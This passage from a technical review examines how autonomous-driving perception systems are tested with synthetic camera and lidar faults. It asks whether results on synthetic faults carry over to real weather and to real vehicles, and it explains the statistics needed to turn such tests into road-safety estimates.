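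These comparisons rank whole driving systems, so they do not show whether the image faults that do the most harm in an open-loop test also cause the most driving failures.

### Thirty-two perturbations in two simulators

Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025), in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, tested image faults on both a perception task and a driving task. They found 38 types of perturbation in the research literature and kept 32. They dropped rotation, shearing and reflection because these can distort a road so much that even a person could not steer by it, and zoom blur because it took 95.6 milliseconds per frame when the faster simulator needed a frame every 33.3 milliseconds.

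The other two excluded methods were the generative ones, CycleGAN and style transfer. CycleGAN works only on images similar to its training data, and style transfer often produced unrealistic textures and colours. Their list contained no diffusion models. Baresi's team, which also included Stocco, avoided the CycleGAN problem by training its networks on frames from the simulator under test.

There were five intensities per perturbation. The team strengthened each perturbation until they could no longer understand the scene, took the level just before that as the maximum, and divided the range into equal steps.

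For the perception task, SegFormer, a transformer, assigned every pixel in computer-rendered street scenes to a class. For the driving task, DAVE-2 controlled a car's steering and speed in two simulators, Udacity and Donkey Car, with a separately trained model for each. In each simulator, the car drove ten roads at five intensities of each perturbation, for a total of 50 drives per perturbation. A drive failed if the car left its lane or took more than 200 seconds.

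These are some of the results, averaged over the five intensities:

| Perturbation | SegFormer's overlap with the correct labels (IoU) | Successful drives, Udacity | Successful drives, Donkey Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 100% | 100% |
| Impulse noise (scattered bright and dark pixels) | 0.41 | 96% | 100% |
| Snow | 0.64 | 30% | 96% |
| False colour | 0.50 | 24% | 82% |
| Contrast | 0.66 | 90% | 52% |
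| Increased saturation | 0.65 | 68% | 46% |
| Zigzag lines | 0.66 | 100% | 100% |

Impulse noise was among the worst perturbations for SegFormer but hardly affected the driving. Snow did little to SegFormer but caused 35 of 50 drives in Udacity to fail. These results are not strong evidence that perception scores fail to predict driving, because the two tasks used different networks and images. A cleaner test would score DAVE-2's steering on recorded frames with each perturbation, then compare those scores with how DAVE-2 drives under the same perturbations.

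Results also differed between the simulators. Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest the cars' physics explains the difference, since Udacity simulates tyre friction and Donkey Car uses a simpler model of motion. Separate training may also have contributed. Either way, a ranking of faults from one simulator may not hold in another.

The success rate doesn't show how steadily the car drove or why it failed. With motion blur in Udacity, 84% of drives succeeded, but the car's jitter in those drives rose from 2.8% to 46%. Jitter here measures how quickly the car's distance from the lane centre changes, relative to the lane's width. In Donkey Car, all 27 failures with increased saturation were timeouts, so the car stayed in its lane but drove too slowly. According to the paper's introduction, every perturbation exposed failures, but zigzag lines caused none in 100 drives.

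### What retraining changed

Lambertenghi and colleagues then retrained both networks on perturbed images and tested them in weather generated by the simulator. SegFormer's score rose from 0.365 to 0.520 in fog and from 0.385 to 0.650 in rain. In clear weather it rose from 0.663 to 0.718 according to the results table, although the text gives 0.78.

DAVE-2's success rate in Udacity rose from 14% to 57% in fog, from 42% to 78% in rain and from 35% to 78% in snow. The largest reported gain was from 5% to 85% under a dark sky, but the 5% is probably a misprint. Failures there fell from 7 to 2, and the other results fit a total of 14 roads, although the paper says 15. Seven failures on 14 roads would give a success rate of 50%, so the real gain was probably about 35 percentage points.

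Retraining used new roads as well as perturbations, and success in clear weather rose from 64% to 78%, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra driving practice. Retraining on the same roads without perturbations would show how much. The perturbations included image filters for fog and snow, so these conditions were not completely new to the network. The car also drove less smoothly after retraining, with jitter in clear weather rising from 2.3% to 5.2%.

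### When the car also has lidar

A camera fault may matter less if another sensor can still detect the obstacle. Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested this on Apollo, a driving system from the Chinese company Baidu that combines camera and lidar data. Their tool, FADE, has 16 camera faults and 8 lidar faults. Seven camera faults are damage or malfunctions, such as a broken lens, and nine come from the surroundings, such as raindrops. Four lidar faults fall into each of these groups.

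FADE generates 100 simulated traffic scenarios for each fault and first runs each one without the fault. If Apollo breaks a safety rule in that run, FADE skips the scenario, so that it doesn't attribute an existing problem to the fault. Ceccarelli and Secci's simulator experiment did not check individual violations this way, according to Tian and colleagues.

FADE then tries four random settings of the fault, such as different angles and transparencies for the raindrops. It scores each setting by how much it shortens the time to collision and how far it shifts the car's path, compared with the fault-free drive. A genetic search then refines the settings until the top four stay the same for three generations.

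A violation can be a collision, blocking another road user, speeding, running a red light or failing to reach the destination. A fault counts as harmful in a scenario only if more than five of its settings cause a violation, so the published counts appear to be scenarios out of 100. These are averages over ten repetitions:

| Fault | Camera | Lidar |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor tilted | 0.6 | 95.0 |
| Sensor shifted | 0.6 | 90.6 |
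| Broken lens | 34.2 | – |
| Overexposure | 28.1 | – |
| Raindrops on the lens | 10.2 | – |
| Mist on the lens | 0.2 | – |
| Lost laser beams | – | 60.8 |

Even the least harmful lidar fault scored 51, well above the most harmful camera fault. Tian and colleagues explain that Apollo depends on lidar for distances and can use it to correct a misaligned camera, but has more trouble correcting misaligned lidar. In a car with only cameras, a tilted camera would probably do much more harm.

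Lidar cannot detect the color of a traffic light, however. When a white-balance fault gave the image a red tint, Apollo misclassified green lights as red and stopped. With a yellow tint, it misclassified yellow lights as green and kept driving. White-balance faults scored only 9.4 overall, but the failures they caused were concentrated at junctions.

Because FADE searches for harmful settings, its scores are not failure rates. They also depend on the range of settings it searches. For example, mist could score higher if FADE allowed a thicker layer.

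Tian and colleagues also tried to reproduce some violations with a real vehicle running Apollo. They chose five faults that had caused many violations and ten cases of each, then repeated this selection five times. They covered parts of the camera lens with paper, scattered confetti on it, tilted or moved the lidar, and shone a powerful torch at both sensors. They used cardboard boxes in place of other road users.

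On average, 60% of the violations recurred with a covered lens, 62% with confetti and 92% with the torch. For the two lidar faults, the figures were 82% and 80%. These results suggest that the simulated failures are worth investigating, though they cover only faults already known to be harmful. The paper reports no matching real drives without the fault, so some violations may have had another cause.

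### Changing the perception output instead of the image

Testers can also skip the damaged image and give the controller a false lane position or a false list of vehicles. Rubaiyat, Qin and Alemzadeh (2018) did both in *Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent*, an early study of openpilot, Comma.ai's open-source driver-assistance program. The program's vision software was not open source, so they connected their own simple lane detector to openpilot's controller.

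In a test of openpilot, researchers planned 5,640 fault injections into the camera, radar and other sensor data. They used a hazard analysis to choose when to inject each fault, for example when the car was already close behind a slower vehicle. The conditions for injection arose in 3,678 cases, and 1,316 of those (36%) led to a hazard, such as leaving the lane or getting too close to the vehicle ahead. openpilot gave no warning in 402 of the hazards.

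For the same number of planned runs, injecting faults at random times caused more hazards in total (1,634) than choosing the times carefully, because all 5,640 random injections took place. The hazard rate per injection was lower with random times, at 29%.

| Fault | Injections that took effect | Hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Rain in the image | 140 | 130 (93%) |
| Dark blobs in the image | 140 | 72 (51%) |
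| Fog in the image | 139 | 0 |
| Blur in the image | 126 | 0 |
| False lane position | 540 | 539 (99.8%) |

The image results mostly describe the substitute lane detector. The last row is more informative about openpilot itself, because the false positions went straight to its controller, which almost never handled them successfully. The test used an old version, 0.4.2, so the result is weak evidence about the current program.

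In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) present a newer framework that doesn't use images. They use "hallucination" to mean any false perception that reaches the controller. They ran 18,356 simulated drives through a junction without traffic lights, 9,661 of them with the injection module switched on. Five cars with right of way crossed from the left, and the automated car had to choose a gap.

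About 1% of the baseline drives ended in a collision. The table shows how much each fault multiplied the odds of one:

| False perception | Odds of a collision compared with the baseline |
|---|---|
| Missed vehicle | 5.20 |
| Blind region | 4.92 |
| Positions rotated around the car | 2.52 |
| Vehicle that isn't there | 2.23 |
| Delay | 1.81 |
| Wrong distances | 1.46 (not statistically significant) |

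The direction of an error mattered as much as its size. Rotating the positions 25° to the right multiplied the odds of a collision by 7.23, but no rotation to the left had a significant effect. A delay of 0.29 seconds made no significant difference, while a delay of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds. These details probably depend on the junction, since false perceptions of the third crossing car reduced collisions.

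The experiment also compared two ways of spreading the same amount of false perception over time. With an intermittent fault at a probability of 10%, the program decided at random in every control cycle whether to apply the fault, so it was active about 10% of the time in every drive. With a permanent fault at 10%, the program decided once per drive, so about a tenth of the drives had the fault from start to finish. As with the lorry, lasting errors did more harm than scattered ones. Averaged over all the probabilities tested, permanent faults multiplied the odds of a collision by 3.86 and intermittent ones by 2.34.

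The paper's result for distance to other vehicles is harder to accept. It reports that permanent faults reduced the average minimum distance by 1.73 metres, from a baseline of 8.62. But the probability of a fault ranged from 1% to 50%, so only about 18% of those drives contained one. To produce that reduction, the minimum distance in the faulty drives would have had to fall by an average of about 9.5 metres, which is more than the entire baseline. Something else must have differed between the baseline and the other drives. The collision results look sounder, because the odds of a collision at fault probabilities of 1% and 5% were not significantly different from the baseline.

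When a test skips the image, the tester knows the exact size and direction of the error, no generator can accidentally move the road, and the same method works for cameras, lidar or radar. It is also fast enough to run thousands of drives on a laptop, as Nascimento and colleagues did.

Altering the list of detected vehicles directly loses the link to a physical cause. A missed vehicle multiplied the odds of a collision by about five, but the tester can't tell from this how often mud or fog would make a detector miss one. Real errors also occur in patterns. Fog, for example, hides distant cars before near ones. The method also doesn't suit networks that turn images directly into steering commands, because they have no list of vehicles to alter. A good compromise would be to measure a detector's errors on faulty images, including their direction and duration, and then inject errors with the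 same pattern into the controller.

### Keeping the fault steady from frame to frame

Testing the whole chain from camera to steering requires a generator to produce images while the car drives, because the view depends on how the car has responded to earlier images.

The fault also has to stay consistent from frame to frame. A puddle, for example, should stay at the same place on the road and look larger as the car approaches. If mud on the lens jumps around because the generator draws each frame separately, it may push the lane estimate left in one frame and right in the next. In the lorry example, this would turn the constant error into the alternating one and reduce the drift from 50 centimetres to 3, so the test would make a dangerous fault look harmless.

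Flicker can also make a harmless condition look dangerous, as may have happened with the steering model Autumn in DeepRoad's generated rain. For a car with several cameras, the generated videos must also be consistent between views, so that a snowbank looks the same in the front and side cameras. *GAIA-2* (2025), a technical report from the British company Wayve, describes a generator that produces such videos.

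### Driving inside a generated video

Video generators address the flicker problem by producing many frames together. Some are world models, which predict how the scene will change when the car steers or brakes, so driving software can control a car inside the video. Most published tests of these systems measure video quality or how well the video follows the car's movements.

Ning and colleagues report that their weather translator is more realistic and preserves scenes better than simulation-based methods and general video editors. *RealMaster* (2026) adds rain or snow to scenes from the CARLA simulator, including wet reflections and settled snow, but presents this as an extra use of the method and doesn't test a driving system in the altered scenes. *ReSim* (2025) runs a closed-loop test in which a simple planner drives inside the generated world, but it does this to demonstrate the simulator,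 not to test the planner systematically under camera faults.

Waymo (2026) announced a more ambitious system, a world model that generates both camera and lidar data and changes the weather in response to a text prompt. Its examples include light snow on the Golden Gate Bridge and a flooded cul-de-sac. The announcement gives no failure rates and shows no sensor faults such as a dirty lens. Waymo says longer simulations are harder to keep stable, although a more efficient version of the model helps. The model builds on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, and the company's *Genie 4* describes the successor to Genie 3.

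Wayve has made a stronger claim for its newer model, GAIA-3. According to the trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle International, early studies found that its simulated tests closely match real driving and that the rejection rate for synthetic tests fell fivefold. The magazine doesn't give failure counts for individual weather conditions or camera faults. Baresi and colleagues published such counts for generated conditions, but only in simple simulators and a small set of city scenarios.

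These tests need more than realistic pictures to be reliable. Waabi, a Canadian developer of automated lorries, considers a simulator realistic if the system drives in it as it would in the same situation on a real road. A CARLA scene with convincing snow added by a video model could still fall short of this definition, because the simulated tyres would grip as if the road were dry unless the tester also changed the physics.

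## Do results on synthetic faults carry over to real ones?

A developer who tests a driving model in synthetic fog wants to know how it will cope with real fog. The synthetic result could support three claims, each stronger than the one before:

| Claim | Example | Data that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | Model A beats model B in real fog too | Many models' scores in synthetic and in real fog; the streets can differ |
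| Size of the loss | Model A also loses 12 points in real fog | Scores with and without real fog on comparable streets, and synthetic fog of the same density |
| Same failures | Model A misses the same cyclist in real fog | The same scene photographed with and without the fault, plus a synthetic version of the clear photograph |

A synthetic test can rank models correctly but be far off on how much their scores drop. Suppose three models all score 80 in clear weather, and 60, 50 and 40 in real fog. In synthetic fog they score 75, 70 and 65. The two sets of fog scores are perfectly correlated, but the synthetic test shows losses of 5, 10 and 15 points when the real losses are 20, 30 and 40. Even a test that measures the loss correctly can fail to show which frames a model gets wrong in real fog. For example, the model might fail on a tenth of the frames in both kinds of fog, but on different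 frames.

Most of the published evidence concerns ranking.

### Fifteen corruptions and real bad weather

*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader et al., 2025) compared hand-written corruptions with real weather, using segmentation models, which label every pixel. All the models were trained on Cityscapes, a set of street pictures taken in ordinary weather in Germany and neighbouring countries. The paper lists 26 combinations of architecture and backbone for Cityscapes.

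The team added the 15 common corruptions of Hendrycks and Dietterich to the 500 Cityscapes validation pictures. They used only severity 3, because earlier work had found level 1 too weak and level 5 too strong. They then tested the same models on ACDC's real pictures of fog, rain, snow and night, and calculated Pearson's correlation between the two sets of scores:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2 \sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

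Here *x*<sub>i</sub> is model *i*'s score on the synthetic pictures, *y*<sub>i</sub> is its score on the real ones, and bars mark averages over all models. The square of *r*, called the shared variance, is the fraction of the variation in the real scores that is explained by predicting them from the synthetic scores with a straight line.

| Synthetic test | Real test | Correlation | Shared variance |
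|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all 15 corruptions | ACDC | 0.759 | 58% |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 | 75% |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 | 46% |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 | 12% |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 | 7% |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy for real ones, though they warn that this does not hold for every type. The mean result supports a more modest conclusion, that a developer with 26 candidate models could use the synthetic test to drop the weakest. But a developer choosing a model for foggy roads would learn little from the synthetic fog test, and one choosing a model for night driving would learn even less from the brightness test, which makes pictures lighter.

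Results on synthetic frost correlated more strongly with results on real fog (0.680) than results on synthetic fog did (0.349). The frost corruption lays a semi-transparent photograph of frost over the picture, which lowers the contrast much as fog does. The synthetic fog is also crude because it ignores distance. Chance may also have contributed. If the 26 models were independent, the 95% ranges would be about 0.40 to 0.85 for frost and −0.04 to 0.65 for fog. The real uncertainty is larger because many of the models are closely related, such as six sizes of SegFormer.

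The synthetic and real images show different streets, so the study cannot test whether the losses are the same size or whether models miss the same objects. It covers only segmentation and only hand-written corruptions, so it doesn't validate faults made by diffusion models. It also doesn't test broken hardware, because ACDC has no cracked lenses or dead pixels. The same group provides no such comparison for detectors, since the detection half of *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* uses only synthetic corruptions.

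### Do generated pictures predict the ranking better?

A good model tends to do well in all conditions, so its score on clean pictures helps predict its score in fog. A synthetic test is worth running only if it predicts better than the clean score does. *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* (Loiseau, Vu and colleagues, 2023) includes this baseline in its tests of generated pictures.

The researchers trained a ControlNet for Stable Diffusion 1.5 to turn a label map, which marks where the road, cars and buildings should be, into a street picture. A caption ending in "in fog" or "in night" set the conditions. The generator saw no bad-weather pictures during this training. Forty segmentation models, all trained only on Cityscapes, then processed the generated pictures and real ones from ACDC. The correlation between the models' scores on generated and real pictures was 0.85 for night, 0.86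 for rain, 0.85 for snow and 0.77 for fog. For night, this was more than twice the correlation between scores on clean pictures and scores on real night pictures.

Fog is less favourable. These are the correlations with scores in real fog for several kinds of test picture:

| Test pictures | Correlation | Shared variance |
|---|---|---|
| Common-corruption fog | 0.70 | 49% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.77 | 59% |
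| Clean photographs | 0.78 | 61% |
| Fog from the distance formula | 0.82 | 67% |
| SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion | 0.89 | 79% |

Testers would have ranked the models slightly less accurately with common-corruption fog than with clean photographs. Images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 did no better than clean photographs. SDXL images did best, but they were also larger (1,024 by 1,024 pixels instead of 512 by 512), and Loiseau and colleagues tuned SDXL's settings to get better images. With 40 models, the smaller gaps in this table could easily be due to chance.

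The correlation for common-corruption fog is 0.70 here and 0.349 in the study by Agnihotri and colleagues, although both teams used Cityscapes and ACDC. The two teams tested different collections of models, which can change a correlation a lot. Almost any test will put models in roughly the right order if they range from very weak to very strong, but the same test may look useless among models of similar quality. A correlation of 0.85 over 40 models therefore doesn't guarantee that the test can separate the two best ones.

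The correlations were also weaker for individual classes. In fog, the correlation was 0.73 for cars and 0.56 for people, but 0.27 for riders and 0.03 for walls. For the road surface, the class most closely related to lane following, it was 0.54, which means only 29% of the variance was shared.

Another experiment suggests that the generated pictures partly measure general robustness. Loiseau and colleagues used them to recalibrate the models, so that a model's confidence matched how often it was right. Pictures of rain improved the calibration of all 40 models in real rain, but so did a mixture of other conditions and cities with no rain prompts. This result, like the match between frost and fog, means that a good result with synthetic rain is weak evidence that the rain was accurate.

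Loiseau and colleagues cite older research on photo classifiers, which found that robustness to synthetic changes barely transferred to natural ones. They accept its criticism of simple corruptions but argue that newer generators are realistic enough for useful tests. Their night result supports this for segmentation. However, their method generates a new image from a label map, while most test campaigns in this field degrade a recorded frame, so their correlations don't transfer directly to those campaigns.

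### How large is the loss?

Yin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing*, point out that Loiseau's generator changes the layout of the street. This makes the labels wrong in places, which lowers every model's score. If all the scores fall by about the same amount, we can still trust the ranking of the models but not the measured size of the drop.

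Yin and colleagues instead edited real photographs of everyday scenes. They also ran a control that the JetBot campaign lacked, in which the generator rebuilt each picture without being asked to change anything. Averaged over 13 segmentation models, the score on the Pascal VOC collection fell from 84.4 to 83.2 with rebuilding alone and to 79.6 with changed weather. Rebuilding therefore accounted for about a quarter of the total loss on Pascal VOC, and for a tenth on the other collection, COCO. These figures are reassuring, but they would differ for another generator or for thin lane markings.

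Their filter makes the size of the loss harder to interpret. It compares a reference model's error at each pixel with that model's usual error for the class, and drops the pixel from the scoring if the error is more than twice or less than half the usual value. This removes many badly drawn areas, but it may also remove areas where realistic snow causes the model to fail, which would make the loss look too small.

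None of these three studies compares the loss in synthetic weather with the loss in real weather of the same strength. Older work by von Bernuth and colleagues came closer to such a comparison. They rebuilt scenes in three dimensions and added snow and fog. *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues, 2026) reports that this made object detection worse by a similar amount to real conditions.

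### Realism is a different measurement

Ruck and colleagues measured how real the synthetic pictures look. They used two rule-based image libraries and four commercial or open image editors to add fog, rain, snow or darkness to 40 clear ACDC photographs. They then used three vision-language models to judge whether each picture showed the requested condition convincingly and kept the scene intact. The best editor's pictures passed about 3.6 times as often as the best rule-based library's. Fog was the easiest condition and night was the hardest.

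The editors do not necessarily make better tests, because a more realistic picture can be a worse predictor of results on real faults. Synthetic snow gave the highest correlation in the study by Agnihotri and colleagues, although they note that it looks different from real snow to a person. In the fog comparison by Loiseau and colleagues, the Stable Diffusion 1.5 pictures were closer to real fog than the distance formula's on the standard FID measure (163 against 183, lower is closer), but they predicted the ranking slightly less well.

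Developers still judge newer weather generators largely by how their output looks. Ning and colleagues score their translated driving videos partly with a vision-language model that compares them with real bad-weather clips. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for counting people in crowds, adjusts its synthetic rain and snow until selected image statistics fall within the range found in real weather photographs. The paper notes that this does not establish whether model rankings carry over to real weather.

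ACDC could support a better test than any of these. It includes clear-weather photographs of the same places as its bad-weather ones, so a tester could add synthetic fog to a clear picture of a street and compare a model's output on it with the output on the real foggy picture. The traffic would differ, which rules out comparing individual cars, but the road and buildings would be the same.

### The same test on a simulated and a physical car

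Comparing driving results requires a real vehicle. *Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2021) used a Donkey Car one-sixteenth the size of a real car, an 11-metre indoor track and a simulated copy of both. Three steering networks (DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch) each drove one lap with each of 19 image corruptions at five severities, for a total of 285 combinations in each environment.

They scored every lap by how badly the car left the track and how early. The score was the same in both environments for 165 combinations (58%), worse on the physical car for 76 (27%) and worse in the simulator for 44 (15%). The direction depended on the type of corruption:

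| Corruption | Laps in each environment | Completed in the simulator without leaving the track | Completed on the real track without leaving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 60 | 15 | 17 |
| Blur | 75 | 21 | 13 |
| Weather | 60 | 4 | 7 |
| Brightness, contrast and saturation | 45 | 18 | 7 |
| Lower resolution and distortion | 45 | 30 | 35 |

The overall failure rates were similar, at 69% in the simulator and 72% on the track, but many individual results differed. Of the 86 combinations that succeeded in the simulator, 25 failed on the physical car. Failures carried over more reliably. Judging from the published totals, only about 18 of roughly 200 simulated failures became successes on the track. Most of these corruptions were severe enough to stop the car in either environment, which makes agreement on failures more likely.

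The physical car's lens stayed clean, and software added the corruptions to its camera images in the same way as in the simulator. The experiment tests whether a simulated car and room can stand in for real ones, not whether a synthetic blur resembles a real one. Stocco and colleagues also trained separate networks for the two environments, so some disagreements between the results may come from the networks.

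Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, avoided that problem by using the same driving software everywhere. They compared full simulation with a real small car and with mixed reality, in which the car drives on a real track and the computer draws virtual obstacles into its real camera pictures. They injected no camera faults, but the results show how much the source of the pictures matters. These are the failed drives in the three cases where simulation and reality disagreed:

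| Driving system and course | Simulation | Mixed reality | Real track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera-based network, harder obstacles | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Lidar-based system, harder obstacles | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera-based network, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Simulation gave a false alarm in the first row and missed real failures in the other two. When the team gave the lidar-based system the obstacles' true positions, it completed all eight drives on the real track, so its failures had come from perception. Although there were few drives, mixed reality matched the real track in every row, which favours adding faults to real camera pictures over simulating the whole scene.

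Tian and colleagues' physical tests with Apollo come closest to real camera faults, since they covered an actual lens. However, they repeated only cases that had already failed in simulation, so the tests could identify failures that occur only in simulation but not real failures that the simulation missed.

### Training and testing on the same generator

Transfer becomes harder to judge once developers retrain a model on synthetic faults. A generator's images often share recurring patterns, such as a particular fog texture or slight smearing along edges, and a network can learn these instead of learning to cope with fog. Suppose retraining on generated fog cuts a lane model's error from 20 to 12 centimetres on new images from the same generator, but only from 20 to 19 in real fog. The synthetic test would show a 40% improvement, compared with 5% in real fog. Keeping all versions of a frame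 together in either the training set or the test set doesn't prevent this, because the generator's patterns appear in every scene.

The dirt detector of Uřičář and colleagues did far worse on real dirty lenses when it was trained only on generated pictures. Tests on real data can also confirm a gain. *AutoAWG* (2026) added generated sunny, rainy and night pictures to the training set of a camera-based detector, and the detector's average precision on nuScenes, a collection of real driving data, rose from 35.5% to 37.5%. This gain is much smaller than a retrained model can show on pictures from its own generator, but it is more believable because it was measured on real pictures.

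A less obvious overlap occurs when the model under test contains parts of an image generator, which could give it an advantage on pictures from a similar generator. One of the 13 models in the benchmark by Yin and colleagues, ODISE, uses Stable Diffusion 1.5 as its backbone, and the test pictures come from the same family of generators. ODISE apparently gained no advantage from this, since changed weather lowered its score by 4.0 points on Pascal VOC and 7.8 on COCO, slightly more than the average model's. Testers should still check for such overlaps by repeating the test with an unrelated generator.

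### What a sound validation would involve

Validation needs only a few real faults, produced under controlled conditions and chosen to cover the main types, such as mud, water drops, a badly focused lens and fog. Frozen frames need less attention because software that repeats an old frame produces the same pixels as a camera that does so.

For mud, the tester could fix a camera in front of a static scene and take a clean photograph, one through a muddy glass plate, and another clean one to reveal any change in daylight. Photographing an evenly lit white board through the plate shows how much light each patch of mud blocks. The tester can then add synthetic mud of the same shape and strength to the clean photograph. For fog, a visibility meter in a test chamber gives the density β. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 235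 studies and found only three that used such a chamber.

The tester should choose the generator's settings using some scenes and compare results on others. Otherwise the tester could adjust the synthetic mud until the model's errors match those with real mud, and the match would not show that synthetic results carry over. Each scene needs at least four versions: clean, with real mud, with synthetic mud, and redrawn by the generator without mud. A fifth version, with mud added by a simple formula, would show whether the generator is worth using. The comparison may also reveal effects that nobody thought to simulate. For instance, a camera with automatic exposure may brighten the whole picture when real mud blocks part of the light, whereas mud added afterwards leaves the rest of the picture unchanged.

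Several models should then process all the versions. Their scores test the ranking, and the difference between the clean and muddy scores tests the size of the loss. To test whether the failures are the same, the tester has to count them pair by pair. Here is an invented result for one model on 400 scenes:

| | Fails with real mud | Passes with real mud |
|---|---|---|
| Fails with synthetic mud | 10 | 30 |
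| Passes with synthetic mud | 30 | 330 |

The model fails on 10% of the scenes with either kind of mud, so the synthetic test gets the failure rate right. But it reproduces only 10 of the 40 real failures, when 4 would be expected by chance. A developer who fixed the 40 synthetic failures would mostly be working on scenes where real mud does no harm. Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend publishing this full table for simulated and physical driving tests, because an agreement rate (85% in this example) does not show how often each kind of mistake occurs. False confidence leaves a dangerous fault undetected, while a false alarm mainly wastes engineering time.

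The last step is to repeat a few cases with a moving car on a closed track, once with mud on the lens and once with matching synthetic mud added to the clean camera stream. The car, driving software and route would be the same both times, so a consistent difference in the driving would come from how the synthetic mud differs from the real mud. Some of the cases should be ones where the synthetic test predicted no trouble, since only those can reveal problems the test missed.

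## Can a campaign say how safe a vehicle is on the road?

Suppose a developer has shown that synthetic mud affects a lane model exactly as real mud does. The developer still can't say how often mud will make the car leave its lane, because that also depends on how often mud lands on the lens. For all faults together, the arithmetic is:

$$R = \sum_{f} \lambda_f \, P(\text{failure} \mid f)$$

Here *R* is the number of failures that faults cause per million kilometres, λ<sub>f</sub> is the number of times fault *f* occurs in that distance, and *P* is the chance that one occurrence leads to a failure. A campaign estimates only *P*. It cannot estimate λ<sub>f</sub> because the tester decides how often to inject each fault. Combinations of faults need their own terms in the sum, and *R* does not include failures in clear conditions.

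### The most damaging fault may matter least

These rates are invented:

| Fault | Occurrences per million km | Chance of leaving the lane | Lane departures per million km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glare from a low sun | 2,000 | 0.1% | 2.0 |
| Fog | 200 | 0.5% | 1.0 |
| Mud over the lane marking | 50 | 1% | 0.5 |
| Failed colour filter | 0.01 | 50% | 0.005 |

The failed colour filter is by far the most damaging fault when it occurs, but it causes only about 0.1% of the lane departures, while glare, the least damaging, causes 57%. Halving the chance of failure under glare would prevent one departure per million kilometres, 400 times as many as halving the chance of failure under a failed colour filter.

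A campaign that tested all four faults equally often would give an average failure rate of 12.9%, but the average over all occurrences of these faults on the road would be 0.16%.

The same problem arises within a single fault. Suppose that at five increasing levels of fog severity, the car leaves its lane in 0%, 0%, 1%, 10% and 40% of episodes. A campaign that weights the levels equally gives an overall rate of 10.2%. If the levels make up 70%, 20%, 7%, 2.5% and 0.5% of real fog episodes, the true rate is 0.52%.

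Running more tests doesn't show how often fog or broken parts occur on the road. If the developer knows the frequency of fog only to within a factor of ten either way, an estimate of 1 fog-related departure per million kilometres could be anywhere from 0.1 to 10. Weather records and vehicle logs can narrow that range for fog, and repair records can narrow it for broken parts.

An open-loop campaign also measures the wrong unit, since it counts frames and the equation uses episodes. Ten minutes of fog at 20 frames a second is 12,000 frames. If one frame in 10,000 has a dangerous error and the errors are independent, about 70% of such episodes contain at least one. If the errors occur at the same overall rate but in runs of 100 frames, only about 1% of episodes contain any, but each run lasts five seconds and is much more likely than a single bad frame to take the car out of its lane.

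### What 350,751 pictures are worth

A large number of images can make even the estimate of *P* look more precise than it is. The JetBot dataset contains 350,751 images, but they are variants of 796 frames, about 441 per frame. If the lane model does badly on one frame because of a sharp bend, it will probably do badly on many of that frame's variants too.

Survey statisticians have a standard correction for such clusters. With *N* pictures in groups of *m*, and a correlation ρ between the results for two pictures in the same group, the effective number of independent pictures is:

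$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho} = \frac{350{,}751}{1 + 440 \times 0.5} \approx 1{,}600$$

The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption. At a correlation of 0.1, the pictures would give as much information as about 7,800 independent ones, and at 0.9, as much as about 880. A tester can estimate the actual correlation by comparing how much the model's errors vary within frames and between frames.

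If the model failed on 10% of the pictures, the margin of error would be about 0.1 percentage points with 350,751 independent pictures, but about 1.5 points with 1,600. The number of independent pictures is probably below 1,600, because the original frames all come from the same small robot and many may show nearly the same stretch of track.

Most of the variants add almost nothing to the precision of the average. At a correlation of 0.5, ten variants of each frame would make the average as precise as one from 1,447 independent pictures, and an unlimited number would raise that figure only to 1,592. A tester who wants a more precise average should therefore record new roads. Extra variants are still useful for covering more kinds of fault.

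The correlation helps when comparing two faults. If a campaign applies both to the same frames, a difficult bend affects both results and largely cancels out of the difference. Campaigns are therefore better at comparing faults, such as showing that fog does more harm than rain, than at measuring how often the model fails overall.

### When a test finds no failures

A campaign with no failures doesn't prove that the failure rate is zero. If the true chance of failure is *p*, the chance of passing *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>n</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit with 95% confidence:

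$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three, no failures in 300 trials means the failure rate is probably below 1%. The limit would be about one in 117,000 for 350,751 independent pictures, and it is about one in 530 for 1,600.

The rule applies only if the trials are independent and drawn at random from the conditions that the claim covers. The tester must fix the number of trials in advance, the software must stay the same throughout, and the test must detect every failure. A developer who finds a failure, corrects it and reruns the same pictures can't apply the rule to the second run, because the correction may work only on those pictures.

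A run without failures also gives no information about the correlation between variants, since every result is the same. The tester then has to estimate the correlation from the size of the errors or count only the original frames.

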